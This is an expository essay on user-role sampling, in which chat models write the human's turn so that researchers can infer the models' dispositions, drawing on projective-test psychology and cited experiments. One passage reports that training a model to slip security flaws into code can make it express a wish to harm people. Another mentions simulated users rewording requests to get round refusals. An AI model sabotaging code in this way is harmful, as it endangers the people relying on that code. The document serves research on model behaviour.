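# Reading a language model's dispositions from the users it simulates

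## How a model is made to write the user's side

User-role sampling is a method of studying a chat model, such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude, by having it write the human's messages instead of the answers. A researcher gives the model a conversation, or only the opening of one, and has it write the next message as the human. That message is a user turn, and the human character who appears to be speaking in it is the simulated user. Engineers have used simulated users for years to generate training data and test dialogue systems. Some researchers now also study them to learn about the model that wrote them.

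In *Beyond the Assistant Turn*, for example, Shekkizhar, Cosentino and Earle (2026) asked GLM-4.7, a chat model, for two cover letters for a software engineering job at Google, one concise and one long. After the model wrote both, they had it write the user's next message. It wrote, "The concise version is too long. Please shorten it further."

GLM-4.7 wrote the complaint about the letter itself; no human had complained. The complaint is only ten words long and fits four explanations, so it is unclear what, if anything, it shows about the model. It might reflect what people commonly write to chatbots after asking for something short. It might respond to a real fault in this letter. It might come from a general tendency to treat users as hard to please, which could also affect how the model answers them. Or it might be a scrap of training data that happens to fit.

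### One network, two speakers

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. Software picks one, adds it to the sequence and runs the computation again.

A chat transcript is one such sequence, divided into turns by special tokens called role markers. One marker opens the user's turn, another closes it, and a third opens the assistant's. A system prompt, which holds the developer's standing instructions, often comes first. In ordinary use, the model generates the assistant's turn until it produces the closing marker, and then the software stops and waits for a person to type. In user-role sampling, the researcher instead appends the marker that opens a user's turn and lets the model keep generating. Shekkizhar and colleagues write the result as u = M_θ([q; a]), where q is the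 user's query, a is the assistant's answer and θ stands for the model's parameters, which are the same for both roles. They had to modify the chat templates in their software to permit this, and they worked with open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download.

The same network writes both the user's and the assistant's messages, but its training for the two roles differs. In pre-training, a model learns to predict text of every kind, including both sides of conversations. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) compares the resulting model to an author who must model the psychology of many characters. Post-training then adjusts the parameters so that one of those characters, the assistant persona, gives helpful and accurate answers. Developers commonly "mask" the user's messages at this stage, so the model reads them as context but is directly trained to write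 only the assistant's.

A change that improves a model's answers can also alter the users it simulates, because the two roles share every parameter. The user messages in the training data may influence them too. Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) found in *Magpie* that models produce good user requests even when developers had masked such requests in training, and they conjecture that the models implicitly memorise the distribution of instructions. Marks and colleagues describe continuing a human turn as very far from anything that Claude's post-training covers. Developers have therefore shaped the model's user turns mostly by accident, which makes the method attractive but is also the main reason its results are hard to interpret.

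The simulated user's reply also depends on the sampling temperature, T, which controls how strongly the software favours probable tokens. If the model gives token i the raw score z_i, the software draws that token with probability proportional to exp(z_i / T). At T = 1, the draws follow the model's own probabilities. Suppose a reply can begin only with "Thanks", at 80%, or "No", at 20%. At T = 0.5, those figures become about 94% and 6%. At T = 0, the software always takes the top token, so a thousand samples all give the same "Thanks" reply and none shows an unhappy user.

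The sampling temperature can determine what a study finds. Qwen3.5-27B, another open-weight model in the experiments of Shekkizhar and colleagues, wrote no user turns that reacted to its answers to school arithmetic problems at T = 0, but wrote such turns 22% of the time at T = 1. T = 1 is the natural setting for studying what a model treats as likely, because lower temperatures exaggerate whatever was already most probable.

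### Three forms of the probe

The simplest method is to give the model an empty user turn with nothing before it. Xu and colleagues fed Llama-3-Instruct, a chat model from Meta, only the tokens that come before a user's message, and the model wrote the message. Repeating this gave them 4 million requests, which the same model then answered. They did this to make training data cheaply, but they also had a smaller Llama model sort the requests by type. Over half were classified as requests for information, followed by creative writing, advice, planning and mathematics. Since no conversation precedes the turn, its content can come only from the model and the template. A researcher can still influence that content by adding a system prompt. When Xu and colleagues added one describing a mathematics assistant, the simulated users asked about mathematics.

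A user turn after an assistant answer, as in the cover-letter case, shows what the model produces as a reaction. Shekkizhar and colleagues tested this form in two ways. In one, the model wrote the answer itself and then simulated the user's response to it. In the other, they removed the final human message from real conversations and had the model fill the gap. The real conversations provide a human reply for comparison, while the self-written answers come closer to testing how users would receive the model's own output. In this form, the model may repeat the original question or continue as the assistant, which are failures that cannot occur with an empty turn.

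Researchers can also describe a user and instruct a model to play that user. This is the usual way to build simulated users for testing other systems. *Flipping the Dialogue* (Naous, Laban and colleagues, 2025) includes a typical prompt. It tells the model that it is a human user with a given goal, that users make typos and tend to be lazy because typing takes effort, that it should spread its information over several turns, and that it should not overdo any of this. The model usually stays in the assistant's role throughout, since it receives the instruction as a request and responds by imitating a user.

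A chat model told to play the user can still act like an assistant. Naous and colleagues set up conversations in which a simulated user had asked a multiple-choice question, and the assistant claimed not to know and asked the user for the answer. A person who wanted to know the answer would be unlikely to supply it. OpenAI's GPT-4o, though instructed to behave as a user, offered an answer in about 61% of 2,000 such conversations. The smaller GPT-4o-mini did so in about 20%.

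The instructed form has a further drawback for studying the model, because the prompt supplies much of the simulated user's character. If a simulated user makes typos after the researcher has mentioned typos, they are weak evidence of what the model would have written unprompted. An empty turn and a turn after an answer leave the user's character open, so they are better candidates for a projective reading. Naous and colleagues wanted realism instead, and obtained more of it by training separate models on the human side of 343,951 real conversations. Such a model is informative about the people in its data but is not a probe of any assistant.

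### Implicit expectations and how to measure them

A single user turn is one draw from a great many that the model could have produced. The more useful object is the whole set of possible turns with their probabilities. Write c for the context, meaning everything that precedes the turn, and u for a possible user turn made of tokens u_1, u_2 and so on. The model assigns it the probability

P(u | c) = p(u_1 | c) × p(u_2 | c, u_1) × p(u_3 | c, u_1, u_2) × …

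up to the marker that ends the turn. The model's implicit expectation in context c is this distribution over user turns. "Expectation" here is a name for a set of probabilities, and it carries no claim that the model consciously anticipates anything. Nobody can list every possible turn, so researchers use two readouts.

One method is to sample many user turns and sort them into categories. The share of samples in a category estimates the total probability of the turns that belong to it. Human readers can do the sorting, but usually a second language model, called the judge, does it using written criteria. In experiments by Shekkizhar and colleagues, the judge chose from eight labels, including a restatement of the earlier question, a restatement of the assistant's answer, stray planning text and a plausible follow-up. It also decided separately whether each turn was a genuine reaction to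 the conversation.

In an invented example, a researcher takes one conversation in which the assistant has declined a request, draws 200 user turns at T = 1, and finds that 28, or 14%, are hostile. The standard error, the typical error due to chance in the draws, is √(0.14 × 0.86 / 200), or about 2.5 percentage points, so a 95% interval runs from roughly 9% to 19%. If a second model gives 18 hostile turns in 200, or 9%, the gap of 5 points has a standard error of about 3.2 points and could easily be due to chance. Halving the standard error takes four times as many samples.

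This error accounts for random variation in sampling from one conversation, but not for mistakes by the judge. When Shekkizhar and colleagues varied the temperature, they drew a single turn from each of several hundred conversations, which measures an average across conversations instead. An average of 22% could mean that every conversation had a 22% chance of a genuine reaction, or that about a fifth of them were nearly certain to get one and the rest nearly certain not to. Only repeated draws from the same context can distinguish these cases.

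Sampling also measures rare events poorly. If none of 200 sampled turns accuses the assistant of lying, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.5%. The other readout avoids this problem because the researcher writes candidate user turns in advance and computes the probability the model assigns to each.

This technique is older than today's chat models, and it began as a way of grading conversation. Mehri and Eskenazi (2020), in *Unsupervised Evaluation of Interactive Dialog with DialoGPT*, scored a system's remark by how likely a dialogue model was to follow it with lines such as "Wow! Very interesting." They wrote favourable and unfavourable lines for eighteen qualities of dialogue, and noted that the unfavourable ones were generally more informative. De Bruyn and colleagues (2022), in *Open-Domain Dialog Evaluation using Follow-Ups Likelihood*, had a language model take the human's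 part and added up the log-probabilities of a fixed set of replies. *Aligning Language Models Using Follow-up Likelihood as Reward Signal* (2024) brought the idea to instruction-trained chat models. Its score for an answer r to a prompt p is

s = average of log P(f⁺ | p, r) − average of log P(f⁻ | p, r),

where f⁺ runs over ten satisfied replies, such as "That makes perfect sense!", and f⁻ over ten dissatisfied ones, such as "That makes no sense!". The researchers computed this for each of three qualities (understanding, engagement and obedience to instructions) and averaged the three scores.

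Such scores are useful for little besides comparison. If a satisfied reply has a log-probability of −9.2 and a dissatisfied one −11.5, the satisfied reply is ten times as probable, but the probabilities are only about 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000, so the model would almost always write something else. Longer sentences also score lower because they contain more tokens, and stock phrases score higher because they are common everywhere. It is therefore safest to keep the candidate replies the same and change the context. If "That makes no sense!" is more probable after one answer than after another, the length of the phrase cannot be the reason.

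Marks and colleagues used a design that avoids most of these problems. In their text, the human offers the assistant one of two tasks depending on a coin flip: a dice calculation for heads, or a program for poisoning a city's water supply for tails. The human's turn ends just before the result is given. Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. The two candidates are comparable single words. The researchers also swapped which outcome led to which task across 50 versions of the text, so a general habit of writing "heads" could not explain the result. Before post-training, the model chose between the two at near-even odds. In this experiment, the way the model completed the human's sentence matched the assistant persona's preferences.

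A related measure, perplexity, is computed on turns that real people wrote. It is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token, so a perplexity of 26 means that the model was, on average, about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 26 equally likely tokens. On real user messages, Naous and colleagues measured a perplexity of 26.2 for the chat version of Llama 3 8B and 5.6 for their purpose-built user model of the same size. Perplexity measures how well a model's predictions fit actual users, but finding the direction in which those predictions are wrong requires coded samples or well-chosen candidates.

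Either readout can address several features of the simulated user:

- Topic, or what the user wants. This is the natural thing to code in empty turns.
- Manner, from the curt request for a shorter letter to elaborate courtesy.
- Competence. One simulated user, written by Qwen3.5-9B, asked how the assistant had determined a distance that the astrophysics problem never stated.
- Satisfaction with the answer, which the follow-up scores were built to capture.
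- Suspected motive. After a refusal, for instance, the user may explain an innocent purpose or reword the request to get round the rule.

All of these describe a written character. Treating them as signs of the author's own dispositions requires a further inference, and psychologists have been making a version of it for a century.

### The classical projective tests

Projective tests rest on the projective hypothesis, the claim that people reveal aspects of their personality when they interpret ambiguous material. *The Scientific Status of Projective Techniques* (Lilienfeld, Wood and Garb, 2000) describes the main varieties, four of which matter for the comparison with language models.

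An empty user turn resembles the Rorschach test, in which people say what each of ten symmetrical inkblots looks like. Both give the respondent very little to go on.

In the Thematic Apperception Test, the respondent sees pictures of ambiguous social situations and tells a story about the people in them. The examiner looks for the respondent's own needs and conflicts in what the characters want and do. The respondent invents other people, as a model does when it writes a user.

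Sentence completion tests give the respondent the beginning of a sentence, such as "If my mother …", to finish. This task is the closest in form to what a language model does at every step, and the interrupted coin flip is effectively a sentence completion item.

The Rosenzweig Picture Frustration Study, from the 1940s, uses cartoons of frustrating situations, such as a person accidentally splashed by a passing car. The respondent gives the frustrated character's reply, and the examiner studies how that character deals with the annoyance. This is the closest human counterpart to having a model write the user turn after an assistant answer, since in both cases the tester fixes the scene and leaves one party's reply blank.

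The match with the Rosenzweig test is imperfect, which affects everything a user turn might reveal. Lilienfeld and colleagues describe the test's instruction as asking how respondents themselves would reply, so it invites them to put themselves in the frustrated character's place. A chat model writing the user's turn isn't asked to speak for itself. Its post-training has taught it to speak as the assistant, which corresponds to the other figure in the cartoon, the one whose conduct the reply is about.

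## The argument from simulated users to dispositions

Psychologists who read a person's traits from invented material rely on the projective hypothesis, which they credit to the American social scientist Lawrence K. Frank. Frank put the phrase "projective technique" into print in 1939, according to Lemov's *X-Rays of Inner Worlds* (2011), a history of projective testing in the United States. Lilienfeld and colleagues trace the hypothesis to his short 1948 book, *Projective Methods*. If the hypothesis is right, an interpreter can "work in reverse" from the answers to the personality, as Lilienfeld and colleagues put it.

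Much of the appeal of projective tests was the hope of getting past what people say about themselves. Henry Murray, who devised the Thematic Apperception Test with Christiana Morgan, wrote in 1943 that the subject leaves the test unaware of having given the psychologist "what amounts to an X-ray picture of his inner self". There is a similar hope for chat models. Developers heavily train the assistant's answers, including those about itself, but largely leave the user turn untrained, so the user turns a model writes might show tendencies that this training hides in its answers.

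### Two senses of projection

In Sigmund Freud's 1911 account, projection is a defence in which people unconsciously attribute their own bad traits and impulses to others. Lilienfeld and colleagues call this classical projection. Citing 1978 work by David Holmes, they conclude that most laboratory studies gave little evidence that seeing a bad trait in someone else makes people less anxious or keeps them from noticing it in themselves.

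Later experiments gave Freud more support. In *Evidence that Projection of a Feared Trait Can Serve a Defensive Function*, Schimel, Greenberg and Martens (2003) told some participants that they were high in repressed anger. These participants then rated an ambiguous person as especially angry. On a word completion exercise, anger came to mind least among those who had been free to make such a rating. In a second experiment, participants told that they were dishonest reported less dishonesty in themselves if they could first attribute it to someone else. The effect appeared when people had been given a reason to fear a particular trait, a narrower condition than taking an inkblot test.

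Most projective tests need only a weaker claim, that people's personality, needs and experience influence how they interpret ambiguous material. Lilienfeld and colleagues call this "assimilative" projection and consider it relatively uncontroversial. In the late 1940s the psychologist David McClelland gave the Thematic Apperception Test to undergraduates at different stages of hunger, and Lemov reports that their hunger showed predictably in their stories. This could happen without the students hiding their hunger. Lindzey, Thorpe and colleagues write in their encyclopaedia article *Projective Methods* that projection in the psychoanalytic sense is seldom directly involved in responses to these tests.

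The weaker claim is also the sensible starting point for language models. A Freudian reading of a hostile simulated user would require the model to be hostile, to be troubled by its hostility and to get some relief from placing it in another character. Post-training offers a simpler explanation. It discourages hostility in the assistant's turns and mostly leaves the user's turns alone, so a hostile tendency from pre-training could disappear from the assistant and survive in the simulated user, which would look like projection but involve no defence.

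However, assimilative projection supports a much weaker claim than Murray's X-ray comparison. Hunger influences the story a student tells, but the influence may be small, and a reader who doesn't know when the student last ate may not be able to detect it.

### Four premises

The inference from a simulated user to a disposition of the model depends on four claims:

1. The context leaves the user turn open, so that many different messages would fit.
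2. Something stable in the model settles which of those messages it tends to write.
3. A reader can work out what that something is from the text.
4. The same thing also governs the model's behaviour when it writes as the assistant.

Each claim can be false while the others are true. If only the claim about the assistant's behaviour is false, user turns still carry information about the network, but they don't predict how the assistant will act.

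**Openness.** Contexts often constrain a user's response more than they seem to. If the assistant asks for an order number, almost any user will give one, and an answer that nearly everyone gives can't distinguish one respondent from another. Even inkblots have standard answers, and Lindzey and colleagues note that scorers record how many of a person's responses are popular ones. They also describe a test in which people arrange drawings into a sequence and the interpreter considers only rare arrangements.

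To check how open a context is, researchers need a standard from outside the model. If a model gives 99% probability to one message, the context may determine that message, or the model may have a strong tendency of its own. The coin flip described earlier separates these explanations because the coin's fairness provides an outside standard. Claude Sonnet 4.5 departed from it heavily in favour of the harmless task. The context was open but the model's answer was nearly settled, and a projective reading needs both. In ordinary conversations, real people's replies to the same answer can serve as the standard. Comparing two models on an identical context also helps, because the context can't explain a difference between them.

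**Stability.** The model's probabilities for the next token stay fixed as long as its parameters and the context do. The software draws each token at random from those probabilities, which is a good reason to distrust a single user turn.

However, a disposition has to hold across situations, which is a harder condition to meet. Lindzey and colleagues warn that passing moods, intelligence, the setting and the examiner all influence projective responses, and that only a small share of the influences concern lasting traits. For example, the hunger of McClelland's students was real and affected their stories, but it would have gone away once they ate.

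A model without memory between conversations carries over no state such as hunger, and a researcher can restore its starting point exactly. But one set of parameters can produce many characters, and the conversation affects which one appears. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, tracked this in three open-weight chat models. Coding and other bounded tasks kept the models in their default persona, while emotional disclosures and demands that the models reflect on how they work moved them away from it. The researchers conclude that post-training ties models only loosely to the assistant persona.

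A language model may simulate a different user after a long, distressed conversation than after a coding request, even though its parameters are the same. It is therefore best to start by attributing a narrow disposition to the model, such as a tendency to write impatient users after incomplete factual answers, and to extend that claim only to situations where the tendency reappears.

The text alone may not reveal what caused it, because the same words can have very different causes. Marks and colleagues give the example of a story in which a character states that water boils at 50°C. The story's author may believe this, may want the character to be wrong, or may have some other purpose, such as sending a coded message. Similarly, when a simulated user seems confused, the network may be competently portraying a confused person, or may itself have lost track of the conversation. A message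 that reproduces a remembered training prompt may be neither.

Rates have this problem too. Suppose the network in effect chooses among several kinds of user, k, and then writes as one of them. The probability of a message u in context c is

P(u | c) = Σ_k P(k | c) × P(u | k, c).

In an invented example, model A simulates 10% of users as very hostile, with an 80% chance of writing a hostile message, and the other 90% as calm, with a 2% chance. Its overall rate of hostile messages is 0.10 × 0.80 + 0.90 × 0.02, or 9.8%. Model B simulates half its users as slightly irritable, with a 17.6% chance of a hostile message, and half as calm, with the same 2% chance. Its overall rate is also 9.8%. A researcher who counted hostile turns would find no difference between the models, even though A simulates a few very hostile users and B simulates many slightly irritable ones.

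Longer samples can distinguish the two models. Suppose each kind of user keeps its own rate of hostile messages from one turn to the next. After a first hostile message from model A, there is about an 82% chance that the model is simulating one of its very hostile users, and the chance that the next message is also hostile rises to about 66%. For model B, that chance is only 16%. A researcher can therefore learn more about the source from the text than from a single rate, but only if they have specific alternatives in mind and collect samples on which those alternatives differ.

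**Transfer to the assistant.** The last premise is the most doubtful, mainly because of the persona selection model, the account that gives Marks and colleagues' essay its title. According to this account, post-training selects the assistant from the many characters a network can already write and refines it. Each training example makes the assistant more like the sort of character who would give that answer, so one can predict the example's effect by considering what that character is like. Training a model to slip security flaws into code, for example, can make it express a wish to harm people, since someone who sabotages code is more likely to be malicious.

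On this view, traits belong to characters. Marks and colleagues say that it makes sense to discuss the goals of two coworkers in a story a model has written, but that attributing goals to the network is more fraught. A simulated user's rudeness is then a trait of that user, and the assistant is a separate character.

There is evidence on both sides. When Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 a request for a poem about cats without any chat formatting, it treated the request as part of a computer file and continued with lines of metadata, much as a network without post-training might. Here the assistant's helpfulness didn't extend to text outside its turn. But when they gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the opening of a document on making anthrax, also without chat formatting, it changed the subject every time, so at least one of the assistant's restraints does apply outside its turn.

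Experiments on network internals also show that characters share internal representations. Marks and colleagues cite work that identified features, or patterns of activity, that were strong when a network processed text by sycophantic, secretive or sarcastic people. When researchers added one of these features to the network's activity, the assistant showed the same trait. The network evidently represents sarcasm in much the same way regardless of who is being sarcastic.

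This makes transfer possible but not inevitable. A network can use the same representation of sarcasm to write a sarcastic user and a sincere assistant. Transfer occurs only if the assistant's usual level of a trait affects the level in other characters. The anthrax result suggests that this happens for avoiding extreme harm, but it is weak evidence that it also happens for patience or trust, which developers train less forcefully. Models with deliberately planted traits allow a more direct test.

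### Whose disposition?

So far, "something in the model" has been a loose description. It could mean at least three things, and each would imply something different about a model that often writes rude users.

On the **forecast reading**, the network estimates what people in general would write, so rude users in its output reflect rude users in its training data, along with any errors in its estimate. This is the natural reading of a network before post-training, when it has only been trained to predict human text. It also fits what Marks and colleagues call the operating-system view, in which the network is a neutral simulator and only the simulated characters have goals.

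On the **assistant's-view reading**, the simulated user is the user as the assistant persona sees them. If a model writes rude users, this reading implies that its assistant takes its users to be rude, even if people in general are not. Post-training could explain how one character's opinion comes to determine another character's lines. It rewards the network for using what the user writes to prepare a good answer, so the assistant's concerns could affect how the network processes the user's text.

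Some evidence suggests that the assistant's assessment is already under way during the user's turn. In 2026, Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic examined a chat model as it read a message from someone who had taken Tylenol and whose pain was gone. They used a method that translates a network's internal state at a given word into related vocabulary. When the message mentioned a dangerous dose of 8,000 mg, the vocabulary included "unsafe" and "WARNING" before the message ended. In the same network before post-training, it included words such as "pain" and "feels" instead. However, the model was reading the user's turn, and an assessment made while reading need not affect what the model writes when it produces a user turn itself.

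On the **carry-over reading**, the assistant's own traits appear in another character, which Marks and colleagues call "persona leakage". A model that writes rude users would then be somewhat rude itself. The clearest cases so far concern style. In informal trials, Qwen 3 32B sometimes gave its simulated users the "Okay, so I need to" style of its own reasoning text, and Gemma 4 31B often stopped simulating the user and began answering as the assistant. Habits of phrasing may carry over more easily than values, so these cases are weak evidence that a model that simulates rude users is itself rude.

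The readings make different predictions when a researcher changes the conversation. Suppose a model writes more rude users than the real conversations contain.

| Change to the conversation | Forecast of people in general | Assistant's view of its user | Assistant's traits carried over |
|---|---|---|---|
| A system prompt describes an unusually patient group of users | Rudeness falls to suit the group | Rudeness falls, but stays above the group's real level | Rudeness changes little |
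| The same answer comes from a human adviser instead of the assistant | Rudeness changes only as much as people treat advisers differently | The excess disappears | The excess remains |
| The model writes a conversation between two strangers | Rudeness matches similar conversations in the training data | No excess | Both strangers are too rude |
| Further training makes the assistant ruder, with no new data about users | No change | Change depends on how the assistant now regards users | Simulated users become ruder |

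The second change does the most to separate the assistant's view from carried-over traits, because it removes the assistant from the scene without changing the words of the answer. It wouldn't work perfectly, because the network may recognise the assistant's style in the adviser's answer and treat the adviser and the assistant as the same speaker.

The coin flip is the best existing evidence that the network is not purely forecasting. A good forecaster should give a fair coin even odds, and the network did so before post-training but not after. Marks and colleagues offer three possible explanations for the change. The network may have acquired preferences of its own that match the assistant's. The assistant's traits may have leaked into other text. Or the network may have learned to write stories in which things generally go the way the assistant would like, which requires no change to the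 user's character.

In the printed example, the task that the assistant dislikes is also dangerous. A general habit of steering text away from dangerous material would therefore favour the same outcome of the coin flip, and the anthrax result shows that models have such a habit. A coin flip between two harmless tasks, one of which the assistant finds tedious, would be better evidence that its preferences affect what it writes in the user's turn.

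### Checks inside the network

Since different causes can produce the same text, it helps to have evidence that does not depend on the text. One source is the network's activations, the lists of numbers it computes at each token before making a prediction.

Lu and colleagues used activations to map the characters a model can play. They had each of three models adopt 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and collected 1,200 answers per role to the same 240 questions. They averaged the activations for each role and looked for the directions in which the roles differed most. In all three models, the main direction ran from fantastical characters, such as bards and ghosts, to evaluators, reviewers and consultants. The default assistant was close to the evaluator end, only 3% of the line's length away. On the next nine directions, it was much nearer the middle.

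They then defined the Assistant Axis as the difference between two averages,

a = (mean activation of the default assistant) − (mean activation across the other roles).

An activation h is scored as h · a / |a|, and more assistant-like activations score higher. Adding a multiple of a to the activations also changes behaviour. Pushing a model away from the assistant's end made it more willing to fully take on another identity.

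Researchers could compute this score while a model writes user turns. If assistant traits carry over, the simulated users should score closer to the assistant than real users' messages do when the model reads them at the same point in the conversation. The comparison with real messages is essential because the axis isn't purely a product of post-training. Lu and colleagues also found it in models that had only been pre-trained, where it mainly promoted helpful human types such as consultants and coaches. A courteous professional user could therefore score high even if no assistant traits carried over. The axis also misses much of the variation in the model's activations, since all the directions that separate the roles together explained only 19% to 34% of it during ordinary assistant answers.

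Other work has looked for the model's internal representation of the user. In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (2024), Yida Chen and colleagues trained probes, simple classifiers that take activations as input, on a chat version of Llama 2. To estimate whether a user has a university degree, for example, a probe computes w · h + b and converts the result into a probability, where h is the activation and the weights w and constant b are learned from labelled examples. The probes could identify a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status during a conversation. Changing the activations in the corresponding directions also changed the assistant's answers, so the model was using this information.

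Researchers can check simulated users against probes like these, whose results don't depend on anyone's interpretation of the text. A researcher stops a conversation just before the user's next turn and records what the probe indicates about the user. They then sample many versions of that turn and have a judge, who hasn't seen the probe's result, estimate the same attribute from the text. If the two agree across many conversations, the simulated users probably reflect a representation of the user that the network had already formed. If the probe indicates a teenager but the simulated user writes like a software engineer, the model may be producing a stock character instead.

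The check has limits. Chen and colleagues trained their probes largely on conversations in which language models played users with assigned attributes, so the probes may have learned how models portray teenagers. The probes also measure facts about a person, such as age and education, whereas the projective reading is usually about attitudes such as hostility or trust, which would need their own probes. And a model's representation of the user can come from predicting what the user will say as easily as from the assistant's point of view. If the probes and the text agreed, that would support the claim that readers can recover something real from a user turn, but it wouldn't show whether the assistant shares any of the simulated user's traits.

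### A novelist and a forecaster

Two human cases show where the argument is likely to fail. In the first, a novelist writes a cruel stepfather. According to Lindzey and colleagues, most schemes for interpreting the Thematic Apperception Test assume that the main character's dispositions correspond to the storyteller's. That assumption is plainly unsafe for the novelist. They were free to write anything, and their lasting features, such as skill and taste, influenced the text. A careful reader might identify some of these features. But the stepfather is cruel because the plot needed a villain, so his cruelty doesn't indicate how the novelist treats children.

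Now suppose that in twenty novels every neighbour, postman and passer-by is cruel too. The plots no longer explain the cruelty. The novelist may have a low opinion of people, or may be unable to write any other kind of character. We can now learn something about the novelist from this pattern, but it still isn't evidence that the novelist is cruel.

A model told to play a rude customer is like the novelist who needs a villain. Rude users who appear without instruction, after adequate answers on many subjects, are more like the passers-by. Marks and colleagues use a related comparison, in which an actor playing Hamlet has him argue for higher actors' pay. The speech is evidence about the actor because it suits the actor and nothing in Hamlet's situation explains it. The coin flip is closer to this case than to the stepfather, since nothing about a user's coin would make it favour the assistant's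 preferred task.

In the second case, a call centre manager predicts that 30% of tomorrow's callers will be rude. If 30% are, the prediction reflects knowledge of the callers, and it would be a mistake to infer that the manager is rude. If only 10% are, the 20-point overestimate needs a different explanation. The manager may have spent years on the complaints line, or may tend to think badly of people.

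Psychologists have a way of isolating such a tendency. Write x_ij for the rating that person i gives person j. It can be divided into

x_ij = m + p_i + t_j + r_ij,

where m is the overall average, p_i is how person i tends to rate everyone, t_j is how everyone tends to rate person j, and r_ij is what is particular to the pair. The term p_i is the perceiver effect. For language models, i would stand for the model and j for the conversation, and x_ij would be the share of rude user turns that model i writes in conversation j. If several models complete the same conversations, a model's perceiver effect is its average departure from the others.

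In people, this tendency is related to personality. *Perceiver Effects as Projective Tests* (Wood, Harms and Vazire, 2010) reports three studies in which the way people generally described others was associated with their own traits, well-being and how much their peers liked them. A single dimension, how positively they saw others, adequately captured the differences between perceivers, and these differences were about as stable over a year as personality traits are. This is probably the best evidence from people for a projective reading of simulated users, since the participants were describing real people they knew rather than inkblots. The associations seem modest, though. Kenny's *Interpersonal Perception* reports that women, securely attached people and non-narcissists see others more positively, but that none of these effects is very large.

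A model's dispositions may also be linked to the users it simulates without resembling them. Wood and colleagues point out that narcissists may find other people worthless without thinking the same of themselves, and that some people may act dominant because they believe others are submissive. A model that expects rude users could have an assistant that is rude, anxiously apologetic or well prepared. If two call-centre managers both expect 30% of callers to be rude, one might teach the staff to be patient while the other tells them to hang up sooner. To learn how a model's assistant responds to rudeness, a researcher has to observe it with rude users.

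## Expectation, ability and remembered training prompts

The user turns a model writes can show how it expects people to behave only if it is actually portraying a person. Suppose a model answers an arithmetic question, then writes the user's next turn as another arithmetic question. It may expect people who ask one arithmetic question to ask another. It may be unable to write a user's reaction to its answer and produce a familiar kind of text instead. Or it may be reproducing a question its developers used in training.

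Training prompts that the model reproduces complicate the definition of an implicit expectation, because they add to the probability of a user turn just as anything else the model has learned does. The model has memorised a particular prompt if that probability would have been much lower without the prompt in the training data. If the probability would have been about the same, the model has learned something more general, though perhaps about training prompts rather than people.

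### How often models react to their own answers

Shekkizhar and colleagues tested whether 11 open-weight models could write a user who reacts to an answer. Eight were Qwen3.5 models with 0.8 billion to 397 billion parameters, and the other three were OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, and GLM-4.7. Each model answered questions from five benchmarks and then wrote the user's next turn. The benchmarks were GSM8K (1,319 school arithmetic problems), the main and Diamond sets of GPQA (448 and 198 expert-level science questions), and IFEval and IFBench (541 and 300 prompts), which test whether a model follows instructions such as a minimum word count. Researchers can check the answers on all five, so the team could compare a model's skill as an assistant with the user turns it wrote.

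A user turn counted as a genuine follow-up if it referred to, reacted to or built on specific content in the conversation. Copies of the question, continuations of the assistant's answer, planning text and new tasks did not count. OpenAI's gpt-5.4-mini classified the turns and agreed with human readers in 90.5% of blinded cases.

The researchers call the property they measured "interaction awareness", but the follow-up rate is only the share of turns that meet this definition. It is a poor measure of how accurate a model's expectations are, because many people read a correct answer and then ask an unrelated question, and a model that predicted this would score zero.

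In the Qwen3.5 results, the follow-up rate has little to do with skill at the task. All figures are percentages, and the last four columns give follow-up rates.

| Qwen3.5 model | GSM8K accuracy | GSM8K, T = 0 | GSM8K, T = 1 | GPQA Diamond, T = 1 | IFBench, T = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8B | 41.6 | 1.0 | 13.7 | 16.2 | 27.7 |
| 2B | 62.2 | 0.0 | 4.7 | 7.6 | 21.7 |
| 4B | 86.5 | 0.0 | 9.0 | 8.6 | 25.0 |
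| 9B | 89.5 | 0.5 | 7.7 | 19.7 | 36.0 |
| 27B | 95.8 | 0.0 | 22.0 | 35.9 | 30.7 |
| 35B-A3B | 95.8 | 0.0 | 5.5 | 2.5 | 13.3 |
| 122B-A10B | 95.9 | 0.0 | 3.3 | 3.5 | 25.3 |
| 397B-A17B | 96.8 | 0.8 | 18.0 | 12.1 | 43.7 |

Accuracy more than doubles from the smallest model to the largest, but follow-up rates on GSM8K at T = 0 never exceed 1%. At T = 1 the follow-up rates are higher but don't rise steadily with size. The 0.8B model gets most of the arithmetic wrong, yet it reacts to its answers more often than the 9B model does. Differences of a few points on GPQA Diamond could be chance, because that benchmark has few questions.

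Exceptions at T = 0 included the 9B model, which wrote follow-ups to 13.1% of its GPQA Diamond answers, and the largest model, which wrote them to 10.5% of its IFEval answers. In one case, the 9B and 27B models both answered a chemistry question correctly. The 9B model then wrote a user turn questioning whether the answer accounted for the reaction conditions, while the 27B model wrote one repeating the original question.

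A follow-up rate near zero at T = 0 is weak evidence that a model can't write a user, because a reaction can begin in many ways and a copy of the question in only one. Suppose the user turn has a 30% chance of opening with the first word of the original question, and the other 70% is spread evenly over forty words that could open a reaction. At T = 0, the software always picks the most likely word, which here is the first word of the question, and once a copy has begun the model will almost certainly complete it. The follow-up rate is then zero, even though most of the probability belongs to reactions.

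Something like this may have happened with Qwen3.5-27B. Its GSM8K rate was 0.1% at T = 0.3, 4.5% at T = 0.7 and 22% at T = 1. Shekkizhar and colleagues describe the ability as latent and say that higher temperatures surface it, but it seems more accurate to say that the lower temperatures hid it, because T = 1 uses the model's probabilities unchanged. Temperature doesn't explain the lack of follow-ups from gpt-oss-120b on GSM8K, where the rate was only 0.1% even at T = 1. But gpt-oss-20b reached 47% on GPQA Diamond at the same temperature, so that low rate doesn't extend to the whole family or to every subject.

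### What the models write instead

The three families fail in different ways. Across the five benchmarks, 78.5% of the Qwen3.5 user turns repeated the original question and 16.6% were very short or empty. The gpt-oss models restated the assistant's answer in 70.2% of turns. GLM-4.7 wrote planning text in 43% of turns, restated the answer in 23% and repeated the question in 20%. The Qwen figures may not represent all eight models, because they are based on 5,612 turns, exactly the number two models would produce.

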